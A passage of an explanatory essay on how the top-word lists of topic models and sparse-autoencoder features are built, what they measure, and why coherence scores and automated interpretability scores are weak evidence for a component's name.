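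Chance alone will push MI above zero. A word that occurs only twice has an even chance of falling in the same period both times. Mimno and Blei therefore simulate what the topic would look like if the assumption were true. They keep the number of words in each period the same, draw the words at random from the topic's overall distribution, and recalculate MI. They do this 100 times and compare the results with the real value. This is a posterior predictive check, which tests whether data generated by a fitted model resemble the data used to fit it.

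They applied the check to 543,112 speeches from the House of Commons between 1830 and 1891. One topic begins "ships, vessels, admiralty, iron, ship, navy", and the words that contributed most to its MI were "iron", "turret", "clads" and "wooden". This fits the navy's change from wooden ships to ironclads. "Navy" would be a good name for the topic throughout the period, so a topic can fail the check and still have a good name. The Twain topic would presumably fail too, but no single name would fit it. We can't tell these cases apart by the size of the mismatch, so someone has to read the words that cause it.

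The choice of groups also matters. Whaling and Atlantic trade may have been equally common in every decade, in which case a topic that combined them could pass a check by date. Comparing individual voyages would probably expose it, because the topic would consist of Pacific positions in some voyages and Atlantic positions in others. A version of the check that compares documents comes from *Bayesian Checking for Topic Models* (Mimno and Blei, 2011). *Instantaneous mutual information of words and documents in a topic*, the documentation for a program that implements it, describes how to use either single documents or groups. But a check on single documents is demanding, since a writer who uses an unusual word once is likely to use it again, and this will make many good topics look inconsistent.

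### Whether better settings are enough

Most of these failures come from crude models, and a careful analyst would avoid some of them. Schmidt also fitted a 25-topic model to the ship logs, and six of its topics each roughly matched a major whaling ground.

The boxes support this reply even better. Preacher and MacCallum blame Swift's results on several conventional but poor choices. One was a method that forces the factors to be uncorrelated, although Armstrong had generated the boxes so that width was never less than thickness and length never less than width. When they allowed the factors to be correlated and used better tests to decide how many to keep, they found four factors that they could easily identify as thickness, width, length, and a combination of density and cost. They say density and cost were not separated because there were too few measurements of each.

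But Preacher and MacCallum knew what the boxes were. Armstrong had already obtained much the same four factors by relaxing one of Swift's rules, and had argued that Swift, with no theory of boxes, would have no reason to prefer them. That goes too far, because two of Preacher and MacCallum's tests support four factors without any knowledge of geometry. However, Preacher and MacCallum also relied on how easy the factors were to interpret. The equivalent for topics is to choose the model whose word lists are easiest to interpret, which would not have ruled out "transatlantic shipping".

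Adding topics reduced the measured drift in the Commons speeches but did not remove it. The average topic's MI was 135 standard deviations above its simulated value with 150 topics, 80 with 300, and 26 with 1,500, which is still far more than chance could explain. Some of this improvement may not be real, because topics in the largest model have on average only a tenth as many words as those in the smallest, and the same degree of drift is harder to distinguish from chance in a smaller sample. The collection is also so large that even moderate drift looks extreme when Mimno and Blei measure it in standard deviations. With 300 topics, the simulated MI was on average 81% of the real value, so drift accounted for only about a fifth of it. Murdock also notes that in a model with too many topics, some specialise in just a few documents and become less useful for finding common themes.

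Another option is a model that takes account of dates, but such models add their own assumptions. Topics over Time, for example, assumes that each topic's popularity follows a smooth curve. Its creators found a Cold War topic that was strong from 1947 to 1989. Schmidt objects that the curve requires the topic to be present before 1945, and that the model therefore assigns earlier words to the topic that would fit better in other topics.

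In *Topic models do not model topics*, Shadrova doubts that anyone can validate the choice of settings. LDA starts from a random point, so repeated runs give different topics, and any collection has far too many possible models for scholars to compare a representative share. Shadrova thinks this matters more in scholarship, where the topics are often part of the finding, than in commercial uses, where outside evidence such as customers' behaviour soon shows whether a model works.

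Fitting the model several times would at least show which topics are unstable, but a stable topic can still have the wrong name. Swift's method has no random element, and when Preacher and MacCallum applied it to their reconstructed data, they got "compactness" again, with nearly the same loadings. Better settings should make merged and drifting topics less common, but an analyst who reads only the top words cannot tell whether any remain. Checking takes little extra work, since MALLET can save the topic it assigned to every word, and Schmidt's code needs only that file and the date of each document.

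## What a feature's top words measure

A topic's word list comes straight from the fitted model, but a feature has no distribution over words, so researchers must decide how to connect its direction to the vocabulary. They do this in at least four ways, and any of the resulting lists may be called the feature's "top words".

### Four lists

| List | How researchers make it | What a high rank means |
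|---|---|---|
| Top activating tokens | Run the model on a corpus and rank tokens by the feature's activation on them | The feature was strong at this token in that corpus |
| Projected tokens | Multiply the feature's direction by the model's output matrix | The direction itself favours this token as output |
| Amplified tokens | Hold the feature at a high strength and see which output scores change | The model favours this token more when the feature is strong |
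| Document words | Fit a distribution over words to the documents where the feature is active | Those documents tend to use this word |

Only the top activating tokens and the document words are evidence about what a feature detects, because only they come from inputs on which someone measured the feature. Both show only correlations, so we can't tell from them whether the feature responds to the word "court" or to the legal subject matter or formal style that usually comes with it.

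Top activating tokens also depend on how the researcher scores a token. The labels for GPT-OSS-20B's features came from each feature's highest activation on each distinct token, so one unusually high activation could put a token at the top. Averaging over all of a token's occurrences would favour tokens on which the feature is reliably strong. Both methods assign each activation to the token where it occurs, although the activation also depends on all the preceding text. If a feature is active on "bank" only in passages about rivers, its list will have "bank" at the top and may contain nothing about rivers.

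Vocabulary projection needs no text at all. A language model ends with an output matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model normalises its final internal state and multiplies it by this matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, apply the same two steps to a feature's direction d:

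w = W_U LayerNorm(d)

Here LayerNorm is the model's final normalisation step and w contains one score per token. Suppose directions have only two numbers, the normalised direction is (1, −1), and the rows for "war" and "trade" are (3, 1) and (1, 2). The score for "war" is 3 − 1 = 2 and the score for "trade" is 1 − 2 = −1, so the feature promotes "war" and suppresses "trade".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues find the amplified tokens by running the model on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, holding the feature at a high value, and averaging the change in each token's logit over all positions. This measurement includes how later layers process the feature, whereas projection treats the feature's direction as if it went straight to the output.

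Neither method uses information about what activates the feature. The projected tokens often resemble the activating ones anyway, probably because a text about food tends to stay about food. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a feature whose projection has high scores for "Food" and "food", and which researchers therefore interpret as encoding the concept of food. That interpretation may well be right, but the evidence for it comes entirely from the feature's projection onto output tokens.

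### Why a detector's weights are a poor guide

An SAE feature also has input weights, in the encoder, but the largest of these don't reliably show what the feature detects. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why this is true of linear detectors in general in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They were writing about brain imaging, where a surgeon who used a classifier's weights to decide where to cut might remove the wrong tissue.

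Their simplest example has two sensors. One picks up a signal mixed with noise, such as a heartbeat, and the other picks up only the noise:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The detector x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. If the signal is 3 and the noise is 5, the sensors read 8 and 5, and the difference is 3. The weights are 1 and −1, so x₂ has as large a weight in magnitude as x₁, even though it carries no signal and only cancels the noise in x₁.

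The same thing can happen with words. "Court" occurs in legal documents and in tennis reports, while "racket" occurs mostly in tennis reports. A good detector of legal documents might therefore give "court" a positive weight and "racket" a negative one of similar size. Ranking words by the absolute size of their weights would then put "racket" near the top for a legal detector.

Looking only at positive weights does not solve the problem. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the average of x₁ differs between two experimental conditions, but the average of x₂ does not. The noise in the two sensors is negatively correlated, so adding x₂ helps cancel the noise in x₁. The best linear classifier gives x₂ a positive weight, twice that of x₁. The correlation with the condition is 0.83 for x₁ alone, 0.04 for x₂ alone, and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

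Haufe and colleagues' correction replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the detector's output. For a single detector with weights w and output ŝ, the corrected values are

a = Σₓ w / Var(ŝ)

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Each entry of Σₓ w is the covariance of one input with ŝ. (With several detectors, the weights form a matrix W, and the correction becomes A = Σₓ W Σ_ŝ⁻¹, where Σ_ŝ is the covariance matrix of the outputs.) In the two-sensor example, suppose that the signal has variance 1, the noise has variance 4, and the two are independent. Then x₁ has variance 5, x₂ has variance 4, and their covariance is 4. The corrected value for x₁ is 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1, and for x₂ it is 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0. The correction assigns the signal to x₁ alone.

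Haufe and colleagues call w the filter and a the pattern. The filter describes how the detector computes its output, so raising x₂ without changing x₁ would lower the output. The pattern describes which inputs vary with the output. The two generally match only when the inputs are uncorrelated, but neurons are correlated with one another, and so are words. A pattern shows only correlation, so an input can vary with the output without influencing it.

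For a list of words, the relevant input is whether a passage contains a given word. The covariance of that with a feature's activation works out as

p × (average activation in passages with the word − average activation overall)

where p is the proportion of passages that contain the word. Suppose a legal feature has an average activation of 0.1 overall, 1.1 in the 1% of passages that contain "court", and 6.1 in the 0.01% that contain "habeas". The covariance is 0.01 for "court" and 0.0006 for "habeas". Ranking by average activation would put "habeas" first, and ranking by covariance puts "court" first. The choice between frequent words and exclusive words, familiar from topic models, therefore comes up again for features.

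An SAE's encoder corresponds roughly to a filter and its decoder to a pattern. The encoder's weights have to discount activity that belongs to other features, because features overlap, while the decoder's directions have to rebuild the neuron activations. Gur-Arieh and colleagues projected both halves and tested how well the resulting descriptions predicted what activates the feature. For 64 features of Llama-3.1 8B, 27% of the decoder descriptions passed, compared with 14% of the encoder descriptions. For 24 features of GPT-2 small, the figures were 29% and 25%. These samples are too small to settle which half is the better guide to what a feature detects, but the results don't support preferring the encoder on the grounds that it computes the activation.

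### Testing descriptions on inputs and outputs

In their main experiment, Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared descriptions written from inputs with those written from outputs. They sampled 4,160 SAE features from Gemma-2 2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1 8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, along with 2,560 neurons from the Instruct version of Llama-3.1 8B. The SAE features came from each model's MLP layers, which contain the neurons, and from its residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results.

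The language model GPT-4o mini wrote each feature's description from one or more of three sources: the five passages with the highest activation, the 50 most promoted and 50 most suppressed projected tokens, and the 20 amplified tokens at each end of the ranking. The passages contain more information than the token lists because they include the words around each activation peak.

The researchers then ran two tests on each description. For the input test, another language model used only the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The researchers ran all ten through the model under study and recorded the feature's highest activation in each. A description passed if these values were higher on average for the first five sentences than for the other five.

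For the output test, the researchers held the feature at four strengths while the model continued three short prompts, such as "I think". This produced 12 texts of up to 25 tokens. They did the same with two other features chosen at random, then asked a language model which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would be right one time in three.

The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed, with the input test first and the output test second. The margins of error are one to three points.

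| Source of the description | Gemma-2 features, residual stream | Gemma-2 features, MLP | Llama-3.1 features, residual stream | Llama-3.1 Instruct neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| Projected tokens | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| Amplified tokens | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
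| All three sources together | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| Three separate descriptions joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

On the input test, activating passages scored higher than both kinds of output list in every column. Their lead over projected tokens ranged from about 6 points for Gemma-2's residual stream to almost 30 for its MLP layers, so projected tokens are a fair substitute in some parts of a model and a bad one in others. Projection is attractive because it takes much less computation, about 140 times less for describing every MLP feature in Gemma-2 2B, by Gur-Arieh and colleagues' estimate.

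On the output test, the output lists usually do better than activating passages. The Llama-3.1 features are an exception, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues present the pattern as true of every model and type of feature. For the Llama-3.1 features, activating passages scored 71.8%, well above projected tokens and level with amplified ones. For Gemma-2's MLP features, descriptions from activating passages scored 35.1%, hardly better than guessing, so knowing when those features are active gave the judge almost no help in recognising what they make the model write.

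The input scores for neurons and SAE features are not comparable. An SAE feature is zero on most text, so both averages can be zero, and a tie counts as a failure. A neuron is rarely exactly zero, so even a random description should pass about half the time. This probably explains much of the neurons' high scores.

The input test is also lenient. Under its instructions, activating examples should "include the words from the explanation" and neutral examples should be completely unrelated to it. A feature that is active on the word "bird" in any context, including bird flu and the basketball player Larry Bird, would easily pass under the name "bird species and wildlife", since no neutral sentence would use the word in another sense. The size of the difference in activation between the two sets doesn't matter, and one strongly activating sentence out of five can be enough to pass. A pass therefore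 shows that the description has something to do with the feature's inputs, but not that it is accurate.

Even so, between 43% and 70% of the descriptions written from activating passages failed for the SAE features in the table. Some may have failed because the feature needs a particular context that the description leaves out and the five short sentences didn't provide.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared descriptions by hand for 100 Gemma-2 features, setting the one from activating passages beside the one from projected tokens.

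| Relation | Share | Activating passages suggest | Projected tokens suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Genres of storytelling, such as horror and drama | Genres of storytelling, such as horror and suspense |
| Composition: each gives a different aspect of the feature | 23% | Political events and milestones | Days, weeks, weekends and months |
| Abstraction: the projected tokens give a broader concept | 23% | Bird species and wildlife | Birdwatching and ornithology |
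| Different | 13% | Notable places, organisations and events | Self-reflection, purpose and identity |

The boundaries are debatable, and many readers would call the two bird descriptions similar. But the comparison included only descriptions that had passed both tests, so agreement may well be lower among features in general.

The composition cases show most clearly why a feature's name needs to state whether it describes the text that activates the feature or the words the feature promotes. One feature is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that it promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who saw only the projected tokens would probably name it "war" and expect it to be active in accounts of battles.

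The opposite mistake is also common. *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, checked AI agents' explanations of 50 features. Seven of the failed explanations were for features that seemed easier to describe by their effect on the output, and the agents had not recognised this.

### The limits of projection

Vocabulary projection assumes that a direction in the middle of a model means the same thing as it would at the end. Zhang and colleagues call this assumption the method's main limitation and rate the method's evidence as correlational. The assumption is weakest far from the output, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions from projected tokens did worse on the output test in early layers and gradually improved in later ones.

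Some features, such as those that track a token's position in the text, also can't be expressed naturally in words. They still get a list of top words, because the multiplication gives every token a score.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) gives stronger evidence that projection can miss what a direction does. It studies function vectors, which are directions that make a model carry out a task. To make one, Nadaf averages the model's activations on 15 prompts that contain worked examples of the task and subtracts the average on 15 prompts without examples. Adding the result to the activations on a new prompt can make the model perform the task without any examples. Nadaf tested 12 tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and past tenses, on six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

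Some of these vectors produced the right answer more than 90% of the time, yet their projected tokens formed no coherent list. A vector for antonyms, for example, has to produce "cold" after "hot" and "short" after "tall", so no fixed set of words could describe its effect. Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation rather than the answers. The vectors also worked best when added early in the model, between layers 2 and 8, which leaves many later layers to turn the instruction into a word.

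Nadaf also applied the output matrix to the models' internal states on ordinary prompts, to see whether the right answer was readable before any steering. The threshold for success was low, at 10% accuracy for both steering and reading. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked but the answer could not be read at any layer. In three, the answer could be read but steering failed. A small neural network trained to read the internal states found the answer in five of the ten cases, so in those five the states contained information that projection could not show. Function vectors are averages over a task, not SAE features, so these proportions may not carry over to feature catalogues. The results do show that an incoherent list of projected tokens is no evidence that a direction does nothing.

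By contrast, the method in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) gets useful information about inputs from a neuron's weights. It is based on the observation that neurons with a single clear concept tend to have very uneven projections, with extreme scores for a few tokens and ordinary scores for the rest. Most neurons mix several concepts, so the method searches for directions, called vocabulary channels, that are close to the neuron's weights and have projections that are as uneven as possible. After finding each one, it sets aside the tokens that stand out and looks for the next.

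The channels were tested on 400 neurons from two models. For each channel, a language model wrote 40 sentences that matched the channel's description and 40 that did not. The channel passed if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more. Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, depending on the layer, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. A simpler method, which repeatedly takes the top projected tokens of the neuron's own weights, did no better than chance on the Gemma-2 model.

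A neuron's weights therefore contain information about what activates it, but the raw list of top tokens is a poor way to extract it. Two details limit how far the result supports naming neurons from their weights alone. Avrahamy and colleagues chose layers where they expected projection to work well. The language model that described each channel also saw both the channel's top 50 tokens and the passages that matched it best, so part of the success may come from those passages.

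### One neuron, several corpora

Lists of top activating tokens avoid the problems of projection, but they depend on the corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early demonstration of this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and looked at the ten sentences with the highest activation for each neuron.

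For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date, and included an announcement about a football stadium and an event in the Battle of Britain. Those from a collection of novels described characters taking something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Each list alone suggests a clear name for the neuron, but the three names have nothing in common.

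Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set held top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons and in 14% of the sets of randomly selected sentences. But the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets of top examples for random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons that nobody would expect to mean anything.

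Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be close together and share a subject or form. Each collection also occupies its own region, and the furthest sentences in one region may be unrelated to the furthest in another. The highest activations often differed in size between collections, and the ranges of the top ten overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between pairs of collections. The top sentences from one collection can therefore activate the neuron only moderately compared with those from another.

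They also found some associations that held more widely. A word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for 27% of the word-neuron pairs they examined in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages. Only 7.4% of pairs showed this in both collections, so most of the associations were specific to one kind of text.

The experiment's figures may not apply to SAE features, because BERT's neurons are hard to interpret, since they have some activation on every sentence, and because the experiment used one activation per sentence instead of one per token. But an SAE feature that looks specific in mathematical text might also be active in recipes or legal contracts. A list of top activating tokens should therefore come with the name of the corpus, and a second corpus is an easy way to check the feature's name.

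### Attaching words to features afterwards

Document words are the closest equivalent of a topic's word list. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, Girrbach and Akata (2026) argue that features and topics resemble each other in more than their word lists. They start from a variant of LDA that generates embeddings instead of words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a whole document.

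As in LDA, each document has a mixture of topics, θ. The document's embedding D is the sum of many small contributions plus random noise. For each contribution, the recipe draws a topic according to θ, a direction close to that topic's central direction μ, and a positive strength.

Girrbach and Akata then make three assumptions: the contributions are very numerous and very small, each topic's directions all lie close to μ, and the total strengths of different topics are independent given θ. Under these assumptions the embedding simplifies to

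D ≈ a₁μ₁ + a₂μ₂ + …

where aₖ is topic k's share of the document multiplied by the total strength of all the topics. This has the same form as the SAE's approximation, with topics in place of features.

The last step is to find the most probable strengths for a given document. By Bayes' rule, these are the ones that maximise the probability of D given the strengths, multiplied by the prior probability of the strengths. Taking the negative logarithm turns this product into a sum to minimise. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², the first part becomes a squared error. If the total strength has an exponential prior with rate r, and all mixtures are equally likely beforehand, the second part becomes a penalty on the total strength:

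loss = ‖D − (a₁μ₁ + a₂μ₂ + …)‖² / 2σ² + r(a₁ + a₂ + …)

This is the standard SAE objective, but one step in the derivation is less rigorous than the algebra suggests. To treat the summed strengths as the document's mixture, Girrbach and Akata assume that κ, the product of the number of contributions and a measure of their size, is large, but they then set κ to 1 to obtain this penalty.

They infer that features are better understood as themes than as directions for steering a model. The derivation doesn't establish this, because it covers only how an SAE reconstructs its input, not what a language model does with the direction afterwards. It does give a good reason to ask the same questions about features that people ask about topics.

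It also shows how the two differ. A topic in Girrbach and Akata's model is a direction in embedding space, and the model contains no words, so any word list has to come from a separate step after the SAE is finished.

For that step, they keep the SAE fixed and fit a table B with one row per feature and one column per word. The probability of word w in a document is

p(w | document) = π p₀(w) + (1 − π) Σₖ θₖ Bₖw

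where θₖ is feature k's share of the total activation on the document, p₀(w) is the word's overall frequency, and π is fixed at 0.3. The algorithm looks for the B that makes the words of all the documents most probable. The term with p₀ is there to absorb words that are common everywhere.

Suppose one feature accounts for all the activation in a group of documents, and "court" has a frequency of 0.02 in those documents and 0.01 overall. The background supplies 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003, so the feature must supply the remaining 0.017, and B for "court" is 0.017 / 0.7, or about 0.024. This is above the raw frequency of 0.02, so the background term makes the word look slightly more typical of the feature. A word that is equally common everywhere keeps its ordinary frequency in B, so the background term alone would not remove it from the top of the list.

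Girrbach and Akata therefore also give rare words more influence on the fit. Each word's weight is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of all documents to documents that contain the word. In a collection of 50,000 reviews, a word that occurs in 50 reviews has about ten times the weight of a word that occurs in half of them. They also remove stop words beforehand. A feature's top words then depend on π, these weights and the documents, all of which the analyst can change without changing the feature.

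The lists are good by the usual standards for topic models. Girrbach and Akata merged features with similar word distributions into topics and asked a language model to spot a word inserted from another topic, much as Airoldi and Bischof had asked crowdworkers to do. With 50 topics, averaged over five text collections, the language model found the inserted word 54% of the time, compared with 45% for the best of eight other topic models. With 500 topics, the figures were 40% and 32%. As before, the task measures a list's coherence, not the accuracy of its name.

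Girrbach and Akata also acknowledge that a feature's strength does not always match the importance of the theme, and that embeddings carry information about sentiment, style and document length as well as subject. In their work on images, they took the words from automatically written captions and found that some features represent things that are hard to express in language and have very common words as their top words. A feature that follows document length would also get top words, most likely words that are more frequent in long documents.

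## Whether a coherent list is evidence

People tend to trust the name given to a topic or feature more when its top words clearly belong together. Researchers call this property coherence, and they measure it by showing the list to people or by counting how often its words occur near one another. Most of these tests use only the list, which limits their value as evidence of what the topic or feature detects.

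### Finding the intruder

The inserted-word task that Airoldi and Bischof gave to crowdworkers comes from *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009), which calls it word intrusion. Participants see six words in random order and pick the one that doesn't belong. Five are the most probable words of a topic, and the sixth is an intruder, a word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", nearly everyone picks "apple". If a topic's own words have little in common, people have to guess. The topic's score is the proportion of participants who pick the intruder.

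One topic from a model of *New York Times* articles had the top words "committee, legislation, proposal, republican, taxis". Seven of the eight participants picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's five most probable words.

In a second task, topic intrusion, participants read the title and first few sentences of a document and see four topics, each represented by its eight most probable words. Three of these topics have the largest shares of the document, and the fourth is a random choice from those with small shares. Participants have to pick the one that doesn't belong. The document's score is the average over participants of

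log θ(intruder) − log θ(topic chosen)

where θ is a topic's share of the document. A correct choice scores 0. If the intruder has a share of 0.001 and someone picks a topic with a share of 0.1, that answer scores log(0.001 / 0.1), or about −4.6. If two of eight participants do this and the other six are right, the document scores about −1.15.

Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, using 50, 100 and 150 topics. The models were LDA; pLSI, an older method that estimates each document's mixture of topics without a prior; and the correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together. The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They removed proper nouns because early trials had required too much encyclopaedic knowledge.

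They also set aside 20% of the documents and measured how well each model predicted the words in them, which was then the usual way to compare topic models. The correlated topic model generally predicted best, but people did worst with its topics on both tasks. This may be partly because some intruders came from closely related topics, which would make them harder to spot. Even so, the result shows that a model can predict new text well and still have topics that people struggle to understand.

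Topic intrusion is closer to a test of detection than word intrusion is, because participants see a document along with the word lists. Suppose a programming error gave the sport topic the word list for law, and the cookery topic the list for sport. Word intrusion scores would not change, because each list would still be intact. Topic intrusion scores would fall sharply, because participants would see a football report next to a list of legal terms that was supposed to describe it.

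But topic intrusion is still an easy test. The intruder is almost absent from the document, so participants never have to judge a topic with a moderate share, or one whose words appear in a document on another subject. They also judge word lists rather than names for the topics. Each score belongs to a document, so a low score doesn't identify which topic, if any, has a misleading list. The Wikipedia article "Book", for example, scored badly because it covers history, science and commerce, while the article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored well.

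### Scoring a list by counting

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a score that a computer could calculate. The most common is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words a and b,

NPMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] / −log P(a, b)

Here P(a) is the proportion of short stretches of text, usually ten words long, that contain a, and P(a, b) is the proportion that contain both words. The counts come from a reference corpus, which may differ from the collection used to fit the topics. NPMI is 1 for words that only occur together, 0 for words that occur together as often as chance would predict, and negative for words that occur together less often. A list's score is the average NPMI over all pairs of its words.

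Suppose "court" occurs in 1% of the stretches, "judge" in 0.4%, and both in 0.1%. If the words occurred independently, both would appear in 0.004% of the stretches, so they occur together 25 times as often as expected by chance. Their NPMI is log 25 / −log 0.001 = 3.22 / 6.91, or about 0.47. If we add "taxis", and it occurs with each of the other words exactly as often as expected by chance, the two new pairs score 0 and the average over the three pairs falls to 0.16.

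Earlier studies had found that NPMI agreed fairly well with human judgement for older models such as LDA. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) examined 40 papers on newer topic models that use neural networks. All 40 claimed more coherent topics, but none had tested that claim systematically with people.

Hoyle and colleagues then ran the missing test. They fitted LDA and two neural models to Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, with 50 topics each. At least 15 crowdworkers judged each topic, either by finding an intruder or by rating how related its top ten words were on a three-point scale. A neural model called D-VAE had clearly the highest NPMI, and LDA was clearly second. People also found intruders most often in D-VAE's lists, but they rated LDA's lists higher. The differences in the human results were small, with average intrusion scores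 of 70% to 80% and average ratings of 2.5 to 2.8.

To see how often NPMI would mislead someone choosing between models, they repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics from the pool of 150 and treated them as rival models. Between 31% and 48% of the significant differences in NPMI did not appear in the human scores, depending on the task and the corpora. For the best automated score, the figure was about 20%. Lists with higher NPMI tended to get better human scores, but the correlation was never above 0.48.

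Some of the disagreement came from unfamiliar words. Participants said they knew the words more than 90% of the time for LDA, but only 70% of the time for D-VAE. Some topics made of ordinary words were also among those with the largest disagreements. The table shows four topics from *New York Times* articles.

| Some of the top words | NPMI | Participants who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, year, market | 0.30 | 23% |
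| condolences, mourns, board of directors, heartfelt | 0.38 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, welfare, uninsured | 0.13 | 96% |
| city, mayor, state, New York, officials | 0.09 | 100% |

The first two lists are typical of property listings and death notices, and someone who knew the newspaper might have named both easily. A list that judges find incoherent is therefore only weak evidence against a topic, since its words may belong together in a kind of document the judges did not have in mind.

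### Specialised collections

Coherence scores may be even less useful for specialised text. Doogan and Buntine (2021), in *Topic Model or Topic Twaddle?*, fitted LDA and a newer model, MetaLDA, to tweets about Australian politics. They asked four experts to name each of 780 ten-word lists or say that they could not. Naming a list is closer to what analysts do than finding an intruder. None of the coherence measures, which included three versions of NPMI, correlated significantly with how many experts could name a list or how far their names agreed. For example, the experts could not name "red, wear, flag, blue, gold, black, tape, tie, green, iron", which had the ninth-highest NPMI of 60.

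Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, tested six kinds of topic model on 16,917 articles from journals in the philosophy of science. They computed an automated score, C_v, a relative of NPMI that usually counts words within stretches of 110 words. Top2Vec, which chooses the words closest to the centre of each group of documents, had the highest C_v (0.72 to 0.80, depending on the number of topics). But the ten annotators, all philosophy students, found the intruder in only 69% of its lists, the lowest of the six. They did best with BERTopic, at 90%, although it had the second-lowest C_v (0.52 to 0.62).

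The study also introduced a task called topic word mixing. An annotator sees eight words and decides whether they come from one topic or two. Half of the sets contain the top eight words of a single topic, and the other half contain the top four words from each of two similar topics. Half of the words in each set are in bold. In a mixed set, the bold words are the four from one topic, so the annotator only has to judge whether they differ in subject from the rest.

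Word mixing can reveal that two topics with coherent lists are so similar that they deserve the same name, which word intrusion misses. Top2Vec did best on word mixing, with a score of 0.80 out of 1, but worst on word intrusion. The word mixing ranking is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed (κ was 0.27, compared with 0.69 for word intrusion) and the margins of error were wide.

Word mixing might also expose a topic that merges two themes, but only if its top eight words include some from both. It would not have exposed Schmidt's shipping topic, because the topic's whaling grounds were missing from the list.

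### A coherent list for the wrong text

Coherence describes how the listed words relate to one another. NPMI is calculated from only the list and a reference corpus, not the component's activations. A list can therefore get an excellent score even if the component is mostly active on text about something else.

A feature's top five tokens, ranked by highest activation, might be "court", "judge", "jury", "verdict" and "trial". Suppose its activation is between 9 and 10 on these tokens, which occur 1,000 times in the corpus, and between 3 and 5 on 19,000 dates in timetables, diaries and sports fixtures. Dates would then make up 95% of the tokens on which it is active, but none would be on the list. The list would have a high NPMI, almost everyone would spot an intruder word added to it, and "law" would be the obvious name. Another feature that was active only on the same five tokens would have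 the same list and the same coherence score.

Doogan and Buntine found a real topic with a similar problem. Two experts read the 30 most representative tweets for each of 120 topics and gave each set of tweets a name, which the researchers compared with the name based on the topic's word list. One list, which they describe as high-scoring, was "law, bill, power, gun, democracy, control, freedom, rule, protect, legislation". The name based on the list was "Gun control", but the name based on the tweets was "Foreign Interference Act". Most of the words fit either subject, and the wrong name seems to come from combining "gun" with "control".

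They also checked whether coherence predicted how well the two names matched. For the quarter of LDA topics that ranked highest, a version of NPMI based on Australian news had a correlation of 0.83 with the match. The other measures were only weakly related to the match, and none worked for MetaLDA. A single strong result from about 15 topics, out of many combinations tested, is weak evidence, but it is plausible that a reference corpus on the same subject helps.

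### Features of untrained networks

Researchers who work on SAE features usually score a written description of the feature instead of its list of top words. One language model writes the description from the feature's top examples, and another uses the description to judge where the feature is active. This score, often called an automated interpretability score, depends on activations as well as words, so it avoids the worst of the problem with coherence. But many researchers have treated high scores as evidence that an SAE has found concepts the network learned. Two studies tested this inference by comparing trained systems with random ones.

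In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on versions of the same models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. As a control, they replaced the numbers representing each input token in the trained models with new random numbers every time the token appeared.

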